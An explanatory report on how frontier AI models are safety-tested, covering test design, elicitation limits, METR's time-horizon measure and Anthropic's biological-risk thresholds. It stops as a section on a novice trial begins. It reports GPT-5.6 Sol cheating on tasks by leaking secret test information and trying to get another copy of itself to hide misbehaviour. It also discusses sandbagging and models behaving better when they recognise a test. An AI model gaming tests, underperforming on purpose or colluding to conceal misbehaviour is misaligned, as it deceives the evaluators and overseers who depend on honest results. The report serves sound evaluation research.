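# Safety evaluations and audit access for frontier AI models

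## What safety evaluations, red-teaming and audits of AI models are

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do. Evaluators run such tests to judge whether a model could cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting in ways its operators did not intend. Developers, the companies that train the models, test their own models, and government institutes, nonprofits and private firms run further tests. Companies and governments rely partly on the results when they decide about releases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. An audit is broader than an evaluation. An outsider checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, and testing one model may be only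 a small part of the work.

### Frontier models and the points at which people test them

Most of this testing concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model or system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring.) A model can therefore leave the frontier without changing, because others overtake it. Lawmakers more often define the frontier by computing power, revenue or spending, since these are easier to administer. But these proxies become outdated as development methods change. Early rules counted the computing power used in a model's initial training, and developers now get much of their improvement from later training and from letting the model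 compute for longer before it answers. The one-year definition can also miss a specialised model that is dangerous in one field but scores poorly on general benchmarks, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge.

Evaluators can test a model while it is still in training, using the versions, called checkpoints, that developers save along the way. Testing can also take place before the developer's own staff start using the model. Anthropic put its Claude Mythos Preview model through a 24-hour review at this stage. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), the review included checks for deliberate underperformance.

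Outside evaluators mostly start later, shortly before public release, and test a checkpoint through an API, an interface for sending a model inputs and collecting its outputs. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that testing this way tells evaluators little about risks that arise inside the company, and they want evaluators to work there with access like an employee's. After release anyone can run tests, but the safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to prevent harm) then hide part of what the model can do, and the developer keeps changing the product. Brundage and colleagues think these changes can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

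### Capability, behaviour, safeguards, company

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. Some are benchmarks, and others measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it. Almost all developers now run capability evaluations, but the evaluations vary greatly in rigour, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several countries.

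Whether a model would do something dangerous is a separate question from whether it can. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes this distinction from earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues and adds that a demonstrated ability is weak evidence of when a system will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed. Evaluators therefore test behaviour by putting the model in situations where it could deceive, cheat or sabotage, and recording how often it does. Unlike arithmetic tests, these tests can mislead because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would elsewhere.

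In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and look for failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term to almost any adversarial search for vulnerabilities, including searches for entirely new risks, while OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reserves it for stress tests of particular safeguards. The narrower sense fits the order in which developers usually work. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protection. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, and someone then has to test whether they work.

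Some exercises that resemble red-teaming are actually capability tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology experts a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, even a harmful one, and had them try their own scenarios. The experts scored how much the answers would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. Because the model had no refusals to bypass, the exercise measured its knowledge rather than its safeguards.

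Audits also check whether specific claims are true. Brundage and colleagues call this verification and distinguish it from evaluation, which measures or characterises something. Audits, as they define them, include both. If a developer announces that it ran its biological tests with the safeguards off, an evaluator could run similar tests and report a score, while an auditor would check the logs to see whether the safeguards were off. In January 2026 they found that outside work was mostly evaluation with little verification, partly because companies' claims were too vague to check. They knew of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

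Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes doing outside evaluations had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. The UK AI Security Institute alone had over 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had far fewer resources. Both test models before release. Among the nonprofits, METR concentrates on how well models work autonomously, Apollo Research on deception, and SecureBio on biological risk. Firms such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break models' safeguards.

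Nearly all outside assessors depend on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model, which Brundage and colleagues see as an implicit pressure to soften findings. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the result, but it requires them to submit publications for its approval. These terms address the crudest form of the problem, paying for favorable findings, but still let OpenAI control what is published.

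### What a test has to specify

A claim such as "the model cannot carry out a cyberattack" is incomplete without an account of how the tester tried to draw out that capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that, without this account, the claim applies only to one test configuration. It cites a 2024 METR result that, on certain multi-step tasks, how METR set up and prompted the model made a much larger difference than which version of the model it used.

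A complete specification has eight items. The table shows them for an invented test.

| Item | Entry in the invented test |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot break into a small company's network without human help |
| Checkpoint | The version that the developer intends to release |
| Safeguards | Off: a helpful-only variant, with no filters |
| Harness | A command line, a file for notes and a standard set of hacking tools |
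| Elicitation effort | Two engineers improve the prompts and tools for two weeks; no further training |
| Budget | One attempt at each of 20 simulated networks, eight hours per attempt |
| Scoring rule | A network counts as taken if any attempt retrieves a file from its main server |
| Result that changes the decision | 10 or more networks taken: the developer postpones release |

Suppose this model has a one-in-five chance of success on each attempt at any network, and that attempts are independent. With one attempt per network, it will succeed on 4 of the 20 networks on average and reach the threshold of 10 in only about one of every 400 runs of the full test. It falls short of the threshold, so the developer releases it.

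Now let the budget be ten attempts per network and leave the other seven items alone. The chance that all ten attempts at a given network fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11. The model therefore takes roughly 18 of the 20 networks, and the developer postpones the release. The model is the same in both cases. (The independence assumption flatters the second result. Real models tend to succeed at some tasks nearly every time and at others never, so that repetition usually gains less.)

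The right verdict depends on the claim. Allowing ten attempts is fairer if an attacker can fail unnoticed and try again, while allowing one may be fairer if the first failure would alert the defenders. The invented claim is flawed because it doesn't specify which case applies, so a developer who sets the number of attempts after seeing the scores can choose the verdict.

The other items can reverse a result just as easily. With the safeguards on, the same checkpoint might refuse every task and score zero, which would show that it refuses but provide almost no evidence about its hacking skill. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore recommends that tests meant to set an upper bound on risk use models without safeguards that suppress their abilities.

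The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing the harness can change performance significantly while the model stays the same. The Frontier Model Forum reports that replicating a test requires the exact prompts and scoring rubric, and that a setting for the randomness of the model's answers can shift the outcome.

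Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through better prompts, better tools, further training or more computing time. It is the hardest item to specify because there is no clear point at which to stop. Google DeepMind aims to match what a motivated bad actor could achieve with comparable effort, but acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible. The best an evaluator can do may therefore be to document what was tried. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. It calls for a report on the elicitation and transcripts of individual runs, with independent reviewers examining both.

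The last row of the table matters because a score alone does not determine any decision. Developers may also strengthen safeguards without a clear demonstration of danger. In 2025 several did so as a precaution, announcing that they could not rule out that further tests would show their new models had crossed a threshold.

### Why a failure gives only a lower bound

If a model breaks into a simulated network, it can break into that network. If it does not, either it lacks the ability or the evaluator has not found the way to bring the ability out. Some notation makes the asymmetry exact. Let $E$ be all the methods of elicitation within reach of the attacker whom the evaluator has in mind, and let $s(e)$ be the score that method $e$ produces. The ability that matters for safety is the best score over all of them:

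$$C = \max_{e \in E} s(e)$$

The evaluator has time to try only some of these methods, $e_1, \dots, e_n$, and observes the best result, $B$. Because these are a subset of $E$, $B$ cannot be larger than $C$ (leaving chance variation aside). A success can raise $B$, but the evaluator cannot tell from any number of failures how large the gap between $B$ and $C$ is.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that present methods are fundamentally limited because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have elicited the most a model can do. According to the paper, this limit matters less for misuse, where only the abilities that humans can bring out count and a skilled evaluator is a fair stand-in for a skilled attacker. It matters more when the danger is a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human tester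 found.

A model might also hold back on purpose when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that a model with a given ability can behave exactly like a model without it. Anyone who concludes from behaviour alone that an ability is absent must therefore assume that the model did not hold back. The paper adds that pressing the model harder does not remove this limit, but a more discerning evaluator can.

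Further training offers a partial check on sandbagging. An evaluator can train the model on examples of the task done well. The cyber template argues that a model could not resist this training without a sudden jump in its general abilities, which evaluators could look for in the trend across a model family. The check can still fail if the examples suit the model badly or the training does not carry over to new cases. For this reason, the template also suggests setting capability thresholds conservatively, so that underestimating a model's abilities does less damage.

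*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states that limits on evaluation create uncertainty and do not prove that a dangerous hidden ability exists. If testers fail to elicit an ability after long and varied effort, that is still evidence that the model lacks it, though weaker evidence than a success would provide that the model has it. Similarly, in red-teaming, a working attack proves that a safeguard can be bypassed, but a week without one may only mean that the team was small or tried too few rounds of attack.

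A test gives a false negative when it misses a dangerous ability the model has, and a false positive when it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Because false positives are possible, a success proves only that the model can pass that test under that scoring rule. The model may have seen the answers in its training data, or the simulated network may lack the defences of a real one. The evaluator may also use methods that no realistic attacker could. Those methods fall outside $E$, so $B$ can exceed $C$.

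### Three dimensions of access

How much an evaluator can reduce these errors depends on what the developer provides. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues divide access into three dimensions: the model itself, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities of possible next words or the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect or alter the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the values the model computes as it processes an input). Outside-the-box access adds information about the model, such as its training data, its code and the developer's own test results, as well as access to the staff who produced them.

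Researchers define black-box and grey-box access differently. Brundage and colleagues count access to a model's written reasoning as grey-box, whereas Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box. Two evaluators who both report black-box access may therefore have seen quite different things, so a list of what each could do is more informative than the label.

If a model gives a harmful one-word answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who can only read outputs needs about 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, while one who can read the probabilities can find it in a single query. White-box methods go further and can uncover abilities that questioning the model misses. They also carry the greatest security risk, since deep access could help an outsider reconstruct parts of the model. A developer can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on its own servers. Which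 evaluations and audits justify such deep access is disputed.

Evaluators can often determine what a result means from information about the model. For example, a model may decline to answer a question about pathogens because it does not know the answer or because of a line in the instructions that the developer places before every conversation. An evaluator who can read those instructions can tell which. Sometimes the developer provides only an assurance. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but did not share those results.

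How much evaluators can do with their access depends on how much time they have. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators with three weeks or less to find mainly the obvious problems, because that is too little time to build a harness for the model or repeat the runs that went wrong. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the checkpoint that evaluators spent a month testing may differ from the one released to the public.

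## Measuring autonomous capability: METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's ability to work on its own by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that METR expects the model to complete with 50% probability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure because models were outgrowing individual benchmarks so quickly that it was hard to compare old models with new ones. In June 2026, METR applied it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. The estimate was about 11 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model had cheated.

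### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to infer from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

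METR measures how long each task takes by timing paid professionals, who have about five years' experience on average. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. It excludes failed attempts. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or more. If METR has no usable times for a task, a researcher or outside expert estimates its length.

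Like the model, these people start each task without background knowledge of it. When Kwa and colleagues timed contractors on repairs to METR's software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A two-hour task is therefore closer to two hours' work for a new freelancer than for an experienced employee.

The model then attempts each task several times, with tools and a limit on computing. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs per task. METR now uses six, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of published estimates. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task is scored in points, METR sets the pass mark at roughly the level that people reached.

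Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 towards 0, to the model's successes and failures:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. METR estimates the other two quantities separately for each model. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

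$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

For 80% success the odds are 4, so the 80% time horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. METR calculates a confidence interval by randomly resampling the tasks and runs many times and refitting the curve each time.

The 50% chance is an average across tasks of a given length, and a model's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon refers to the time the tasks take people. Models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

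### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.5

In December 2025 METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's 80% time horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. These two points are enough to recover the whole curve relating task length to success rate.

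Four hours 49 minutes is 289 minutes. At 27 minutes the odds of success are 4, so

$$4 = \left(\frac{289}{27}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 10.7} \approx 0.585$$

Each doubling of task length lowers the logarithm of the odds by $0.585 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.4. Put differently, each doubling multiplies the odds by about two thirds. For a 16-hour task (960 minutes):

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{289}{960}\right)^{0.585} \approx 0.495, \qquad p \approx \frac{0.495}{1.495} \approx 0.33$$

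On this curve, Opus 4.5 has about a one-in-three chance of completing a task that takes a person 16 hours, or two working days. The curve is very flat, since the predicted success rate falls only from 80% to 33% as task length increases about 36-fold, from 27 minutes to 16 hours.

Some of that flatness came from an error in METR's software, which had been penalising steep slopes and so made all the curves slightly too shallow. METR (2026) reported the error in March, and correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The one-in-three figure is therefore probably a little high.

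The interval around the estimate matters much more. On the old suite of 170 tasks, it ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes (about 1.8 to 21 hours).

### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails. In January 2026, it expanded its suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). This raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 only from 289 to 320 minutes, but it lowered the top of the confidence interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

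The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, used up most of that gain by solving some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR's interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. METR now warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable.

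Once a model passes most of the long tasks, the short ones start to decide where the curve crosses 50%. METR demonstrated this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The fitted curve had been flat because it had to allow for a few odd failures on easy tasks. Without those failures it could be steeper, and it crossed the halfway line sooner. (The 80% horizon nearly doubled, which is the direction one would expect.)

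A few tasks can have a similar effect at the other end. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40%, to just over seven hours, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR thinks the high scores are legitimate and sees the drop as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

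METR also had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the other 26. Its own analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are noisy, the tasks that look longest are more likely to be overestimated, so this noise probably inflates the time horizons of the strongest models. One correction METR tried would reduce those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

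Nguyen and Fithian (2026), who are outside statisticians, reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that using one slope for all models predicts unseen results better than using a separate slope for each, as METR had found in March. The slope of 0.585 for Opus 4.5 is therefore partly noise. They also found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take humans 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

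Other critics doubt that the tasks mean much. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are contrived and that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR concedes much of the first objection. Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on messier tasks, such as those in a changing environment, though performance on these improved at a similar rate. I think the objections seriously weaken the claim that a model can do a day of a professional's work, but do less to weaken the claim that one model is more capable than another.

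Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single horizon estimate. If the suite's tasks at some length are easy, every model's estimate rises together and the growth rate hardly changes. They found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On the enlarged suite, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, which the name suggests lacked the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). METR could also read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI provided a guide to setting up Codex, its harness for programming work, and answered a questionnaire about risks inside the company.

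METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested on ReAct, one of its standard harnesses. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

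METR's standard rule is to count such runs as failures. It also calculated what would happen under two other rules:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The standard estimate depends heavily on which runs reviewers identify as cheating, and its interval extends well past 16 hours. Discarding those runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour estimate is nine times the length of the longest task in the suite.

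Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model succeeds within the rules. But a model may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly, so a disqualified run, like any other failure, does not prove that the model was unable to do the task. Counting cheating as success credits the model with programming work it never did, although breaking into a hidden test suite takes a different kind of skill. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Some of the gap between 11 and 270 hours may come from METR's instructions.

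Sol was an extreme case of a problem METR had seen before. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting the tests.

METR still assessed the risk, concluding that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, would not make fully automated AI research possible, and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion seems reasonable, but the time horizon contributed little to it. Much of the evidence came from the company whose model was being tested, and extrapolating from a trend is least useful for spotting a model that departs from it.

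OpenAI had told METR about incidents from its internal use of Sol, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, since the same monitoring might catch worse ones. It would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a test before release cannot determine whether a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour, and that evaluators would need deep access to internal systems to find out. It later had that kind of access during an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported.

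### The same problem in other benchmarks

A model can get two very different scores on the same benchmark without cheating. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into game-like environments without instructions and tests whether it can work out the rules and the goal. People solve essentially all of these environments. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, which the foundation calls a provider adapter.

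Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explained that the scores differed because the adapter let Astra keep its reasoning between moves. The standard harness deletes that reasoning after every move so that models from different companies face the same conditions. Both scores came from the same model. The 99.9% score is arguably fairer to compare with human performance, since human players remember what they have just tried. The 62.7% score is the right one for ranking Astra against rivals that ran on the standard harness. Neither score shows whether Astra has general intelligence. ARC Prize cautioned that its closed puzzle environments do not capture the open-endedness of the real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

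SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to real open-source software, had faults in its scoring. A program checks each repair by running tests on it. Kwa and colleagues called the benchmark an industry standard in 2025 and used it to check their own trend. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. Faulty tests lower a model's score and leaked problems raise it, so nobody can correct a published score without knowing the size of both effects.

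### OpenAI's playbook for evaluation reports

Four weeks before METR published its Sol results, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) set out what OpenAI thinks an outside evaluator should disclose. It recommends choosing the harness to suit the claim being tested. To show what a model can do at its best, evaluators should use the strongest credible harness and the budget a capable user would have. To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and choose the harnesses in advance. To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest attack a defined adversary could manage.

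A report should then state which claim it supports, describe the tasks, and identify the system, including its tools, harness and safeguards. It should also give the budget in tokens (the fragments of text that models process), attempts, time and cost. OpenAI also wants evaluators to explain how they elicited the result and how they checked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. They should report how any confirmed cases affected the score. If performance is still rising at the largest budget they tried, they should call the result a lower bound.

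METR's Sol report handles cheating well, which mattered most. It defines cheating, gives examples and shows the estimate under each scoring rule. But it omits the cheating rate and the token budget, and does not specify whether the time horizon comes from the final checkpoint or the railfree version. The test also does not match METR's conclusion that Sol could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI praises METR's fixed setup as a way to compare models, but this conclusion is about the most Sol can do, which by OpenAI's own scheme requires the strongest credible harness. METR first tunes its setup on a small set of practice tasks, which reduces the mismatch but does not remove it.

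OpenAI's own announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, does worse, giving the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in its opening paragraph without mentioning the harness or the 62.7%. The higher score is legitimate evidence of what Astra can do with its memory intact. But the same paragraph calls the model state-of-the-art in several fields, and a reader could easily take 99.9% as a lead over rivals tested under the same conditions. The playbook addresses third-party evaluators, so OpenAI was not strictly breaking its own rule.

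SWE-bench Verified shows that disclosure is not enough, because a developer could have reported its harness, budget and prompts in full and still published a score distorted by faulty tests. OpenAI lists broken tasks as a standard risk and tells evaluators to review samples in every assessment. But finding the 82 problems took an audit of the benchmark, and it makes little sense for every evaluator to repeat that work.

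Most of this is sound advice, and much of it could make OpenAI's models look more dangerous, since stronger elicitation tends to produce higher scores on tests of dangerous ability. But OpenAI is writing rules for the people who test its own models. It asks evaluators to run its models in Codex as a minimum. It also suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing programming agents from different companies, and that might favour the models OpenAI built to work with it. It warns, correctly, that attackers' budgets in a safeguard test can be unrealistically large, but a developer could use the same argument against an unwelcome finding. These choices could spread well beyond OpenAI's own evaluations. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents the playbook's disclosures as a foundation for common standards, and describes the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found,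 as a body that will turn such standards into criteria for assessors.

OpenAI's list does not cover the terms between evaluator and developer, so an evaluator could follow it fully without disclosing them. METR did disclose its terms for the Sol evaluation. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

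## Testing for biological misuse: a laboratory trial and the red-teaming of safeguards

Unlike a METR time horizon, tests for biological misuse often commit a developer to a course of action, because the developer has decided in advance what it will do if a model proves too capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 covers the whole process, from a feared harm to a decision. The two names refer to one model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. It offered Mythos 5, which lacks some of these classifiers, only to vetted partners.

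### From a feared harm to a threshold

Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) harms. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. It crosses CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting the specialists whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing new weapons. OpenAI also sets thresholds for cyberattacks.

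Neither of Anthropic's definitions contains a number, so it needs proxy tests for the harm. It sets a threshold for "notable capability" on most of the automated ones. For CB-1, Anthropic ran these tests on an earlier, helpful-only version of the model.

| Automated test for CB-1 | Mark | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Second long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.91 |
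| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.56 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | All 10 pathogens, on at least one screening method | 2 of 10 |

The model passed only two of the four marks, but Anthropic treats it as having CB-1 abilities anyway. The scores had little influence on that decision. Expert testers had found the model very useful, and Anthropic would place a model this strong above CB-1 unless there was compelling evidence against doing so. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4 a year earlier and released it under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. Fable 5's protections include classifiers that block requests in real time, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the weights.

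Anthropic also discounted Mythos 5's score of 0.77. Two earlier models had scored 0.81 and 0.82 on the same task, and Anthropic attributes the drop to Mythos 5's shorter answers, which skip small steps that earn points. The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic is being cautious here by treating the model as more capable than its score suggests. But a developer could discount an alarming score in the same way, and a reader without the transcripts could not check either explanation.

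### Why Anthropic ruled out CB-2

Anthropic decided that the model fell short of CB-2, despite substantial evidence that it might qualify. It calls this judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

The strongest evidence came from an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop from an imagined engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using language models. All six pairs used Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The pairs produced their plans in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

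Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is consistent with that, but six teams are too few to establish it. If all six were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, and that outcome would not be very rare even if the specialists had a modest advantage. Every team used the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it.

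Automated tests supported the same conclusion. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied unpublished data so that Mythos 5 could not have seen the answers in training. The model exceeded the 90th percentile of 57 skilled human participants at predicting how genetic sequences would perform. Anthropic considers this kind of ability necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences.

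Anthropic weighed these results against the model's weaknesses. Mythos 5 combined published knowledge well but rarely proposed anything that reviewers considered new. It also carried out plans despite having noticed flaws in them. In another exercise, five teams of three planned a catastrophic scenario on paper, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also gives less weight to impressive results from short tests because it has found that models tend to do worse in real work.

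When Anthropic is unsure about CB-1, it assumes that the model has crossed the threshold, but it treated the model as below the CB-2 threshold despite its doubts. This difference is partly justified, because Anthropic had specific evidence that the model was weak on CB-2. But no score was decisive, and Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer alone makes the final decision, after receiving the internally reviewed findings.

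The ruling mattered less than it might have because Anthropic strengthened the safeguards anyway, giving Fable 5 new classifiers for advanced biology. In Anthropic's apps, these classifiers pass flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Only vetted users can access Fable 5's full biological abilities. Anthropic rated the remaining risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model. It also acknowledged that a determined state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the model without its safeguards, for instance by stealing its weights.

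Anthropic reached the same verdict on later models. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2, and in September it decided the same about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic depends on exercises that need a lot of human work. Outsiders would find these exercises hard to repeat, and Anthropic itself can run only a few before each release.

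### What version 3.0 of the policy changed

The thresholds belong to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company describes as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the new version puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models together. If a new model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, Anthropic must also explain how the model changes that analysis.

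AINews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy* reports that Risk Reports come out every three to six months and that outside experts must review them under certain conditions. SecureBio has reviewed one. The article also reports that Anthropic acknowledged growing uncertainty about how to measure biological thresholds. The treatment of Mythos 5 fits this approach, since a strict rule would have made new safeguards depend on a judgment Anthropic was unsure of.

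Version 3.0 also weakened Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A worrying test result may therefore still lead to stronger safeguards, but it no longer guarantees a pause if those safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic can also revise the policy whenever it likes. It judged Mythos 5 against version 3.3 in June, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect a month later.

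### A trial with 153 novices

Anthropic's human exercises produced written plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do the physical work. The researchers describe it as the largest and longest trial of its kind.

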